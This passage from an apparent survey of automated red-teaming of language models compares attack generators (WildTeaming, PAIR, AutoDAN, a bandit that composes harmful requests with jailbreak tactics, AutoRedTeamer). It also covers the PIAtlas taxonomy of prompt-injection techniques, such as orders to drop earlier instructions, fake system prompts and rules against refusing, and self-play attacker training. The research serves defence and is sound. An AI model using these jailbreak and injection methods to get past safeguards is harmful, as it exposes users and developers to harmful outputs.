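| PAIR | 94.3% | 59.5% | 0.53 |
| AutoDAN | 89.3% | 19.4% | 0.97 |

An attacker that only ever found one attack would have a variety score of 20%. AutoDAN scored close to that, so it hardly ever found a second attack. This shows the danger of using whole human attacks as starting examples, because the search can stay close to them. WildTeaming broke the attacks into tactics and recombined them, which gave much more variety. Its advantage was smaller against GPT-4, where its variety score was 60.1% and PAIR's was 44.9%.

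Two attacks count as different in these scores if their embedding similarity is below 0.75, so the scores partly measure wording. The researchers counted 55 kinds of tactics in WildTeaming's successful attacks on Vicuna and 27 in PAIR's.

### Learning which combinations work

Choosing requests and tactics at random wastes many attempts on combinations that don't work. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) takes its library of about 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 tactics from WildTeaming. Choosing one request and two tactics gives more than 8 trillion combinations, far too many to try.

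Their method adds a bandit algorithm, like the one that chose jailbreaks for the "average Jane" user. In every round, the program draws 500 combinations at random, and a tiny neural network predicts each one's score and how uncertain that prediction is. The program then draws a random score for each combination from a bell curve centered on the predicted score, with the uncertainty as its spread, and tries the combination with the highest draw.

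The random draw lets the bandit try uncertain combinations. Suppose the network predicts 0.5 for one combination, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and 0.3 for another, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The second still gets the higher draw about a quarter of the time. If it succeeds, the network also raises its predictions for similar combinations. A combination that has succeeded can't be used again, so the bandit has to apply what it has learned to new ones.

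Zymet and colleagues tested two versions of an automated attacker, one that explores widely and one that concentrates on what has worked. Each made 10,000 attempts against Llama 3 70B.

| | Random choice | Bandit that explores | Bandit that concentrates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 8.8% | 15.5% | 45.0% |
| Different requests among the successes | 864 | 1,321 | 1,052 |
| Different tactics among the successes | 876 | 1,414 | 2,933 |
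| Average similarity of successful attacks | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

These success rates are far below those in the WildTeaming comparison because they count single attempts. The exploring bandit succeeded more often than random choice without making its attacks noticeably more alike. The concentrating bandit succeeded five times as often as random choice, but its 4,500 successes came from only 1,052 requests. A human library evidently doesn't stop an attacker from narrowing when it learns from success.

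The number of successful tactics also overstates their variety. When Zymet and colleagues grouped the exploring bandit's 1,414 tactics by meaning, they got nine families, including role play, fictional settings and disguised text.

What the bandit learns partly carries over to other models. After training on Mistral 7B, the concentrating version succeeded on 25.4% of its attempts against Llama 3 70B, nearly three times the rate for random choice. But the bandit can only choose from the library of recorded tactics, so although it might find an effective pairing that no person has tried, it can't add new tactics.

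### Human-made and machine-made libraries

*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds attacks to its library. One agent started with four attacks, searched for recent research papers, and programmed attacks from them or from new combinations of their ideas. It kept the eight that worked at least 30% of the time on a small test. A second agent chooses which attacks to apply to each request, using a record of what has worked before.

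| Library | Success rate on Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|
| Human-made attacks only | 75% |
| Machine-made attacks only | 78% |
| Both | 82% |

(The paper's text gives 86% for the combined library.) The combined library did best, but the differences are small. If the test used all 240 requests from the main experiment, the 95% interval for the 7-point gap between the combined and human-made libraries runs from just below zero to about 14 points.

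The labels "human" and "machine-made" are also imprecise. One of the "human" attacks is PAIR, in which a language model writes the jailbreak, and the "machine-made" attacks come largely from papers by human researchers. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the value of adding recent research to an old library than for the claim that machines don't need people's ideas.

A library of attacks needs a way to choose among them because the same attack can work much better on one model than on another. One fixed jailbreak, written by a well-known expert, worked on 91% of requests to Mixtral, 63% to Llama 3.1 70B and 14% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Zhou and colleagues got 28% on Claude by combining attacks.

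### A shared list of techniques

Human records can also serve as labels for checking what an attacker has covered. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, published such a scheme for prompt injection and called it PIAtlas. They merged 20 public datasets into a collection of 444,498 distinct attack instructions and labelled several thousand of them. The labels ignore what the attacker wants and how the text arrives. They describe only how the text gets the model to obey, which the scheme divides into six classes:

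| What the attacker manipulates | An example |
|---|---|
| The instruction itself | An order to drop earlier instructions |
| The apparent source | Text formatted like a system prompt |
| How easily the text can be inspected | An encoded instruction |
| The reason to comply | A claim of urgency |
| The situation | A role for the model to play |
| The form of the response | A rule against refusing |

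Each class contains more specific techniques, and one attack can belong to several classes. The labels showed that most attacks combine several techniques from only a few classes, and that widely used tests for agents cover only part of the list. Contestants in LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people could adapt their attacks, favoured classes that those tests cover poorly, so a developer who relied on the tests would have had little warning of these attacks.

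The same labels could show whether a learned attacker finds what people find. If contestants' successful injections fell into five classes and the attacker's into only two of those, the developer would know which three it had missed, even if it had the higher success rate. Ordinary embedding distance doesn't distinguish techniques well enough for this, but Damianakis and Psounis got better results by instructing an embedding model to represent how an attack is built. The agreement between the model's groups and their labels was then about halfway between chance and a perfect match.

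A new technique can go unnoticed within a broad class, though. GPT-Red's fake reasoning would probably go under "apparent source", along with thousands of crude imitations of system prompts, and a developer who counted only classes would think the technique was already covered. The specific techniques within each class are more useful for spotting new attacks, but someone has to keep adding to them. Damianakis and Psounis treat the six classes as a hypothesis and set out rules for adding or removing one.

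### Rewarding resemblance

The most direct way to use human records is to reward an attacker for staying close to them. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a weak form of this in Self-RedTeam, which first appeared in 2025. One model plays both attacker and target. As the attacker, it rewrites a harmful or harmless seed request. It gets a bonus if a classifier gives the rewrite the same label as the seed, and a penalty if the label changes.

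This stops the attacker from turning every harmless seed into a harmful request. The attacker can also win by getting the target to refuse a harmless request, so the target can't do well by refusing everything. But the bonus depends only on the label, so an attacker could turn a request about deleting government files into one about a disinformation campaign and still earn it.

When the researchers trained only the attacker and left the target fixed, the attacks converged on a few themes, such as social media campaigns, even though the seeds differed. When they trained the target too, the attacks were 17.8% more diverse by embedding distance. Varied seeds therefore don't guarantee varied attacks, even with a bonus for keeping the seed's intent.

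A stronger reward would compare each attack with real human ones. Suppose a designer multiplies the success rate by a resemblance score from 0 to 1:

| Attack | Success rate | Resemblance | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of a recorded attack | 20% | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| Variation on a recorded attack | 50% | 0.7 | **0.35** |
| New technique | 60% | 0.2 | 0.12 |

The variation earns the highest reward, as a designer who wants realistic attacks would hope. But the new technique earns less than a plain copy, even though it works three times as often, so the attacker would learn to avoid the weakness that the developer knows least about.

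If the reward only measures how closely each attack resembles a human one, an attacker could earn a high score every time by producing endless variations on a single popular jailbreak. For the attacker to match the range of human attacks, the reward would also have to depend on how often it uses each technique.

### What the records leave out

The attacks in a human record depend on how it was collected. WildTeaming's library comes only from single messages, while most of the successful jailbreaks in the 2024 human study took several messages. The library also contains only prompts that a moderation tool flagged and that worked on a weakly defended model, so it has few of the subtle attacks needed to break a strong model.

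Li and colleagues published 537 of their red-teamers' successful conversations, which helps to fill the first gap. But on legal advice they removed many conversations about biology, chemistry and computer security, so an attacker trained on the published ones would learn least about some of the most dangerous subjects. PIAtlas covers only datasets whose licences allow anyone to redistribute them, so it excludes AI companies' private collections, which may hold the best evidence about real attackers.

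Human attack records also become outdated. GPT-5.6 resisted every human attack from the 2025 challenge, so an attacker trained to resemble those records would learn attacks that fail against it. A library of tactics probably stays useful longer than a list of finished attacks, because a tactic can work again with new wording or in a new combination, but a developer still has to keep adding to it.

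These drawbacks are smallest when human records influence an attacker's starting point without limiting what it can try afterwards. For instance, Li's red-teamers could supply the opening moves of a conversation, while the reward depends only on whether the attack works and obeys the access rules. Labels are safer still, because the developer can apply them after training, when they can't affect what the attacker learns. A resemblance reward carries the most risk and suits a narrower purpose, such as estimating how a model would perform against the kinds of people already in the records.
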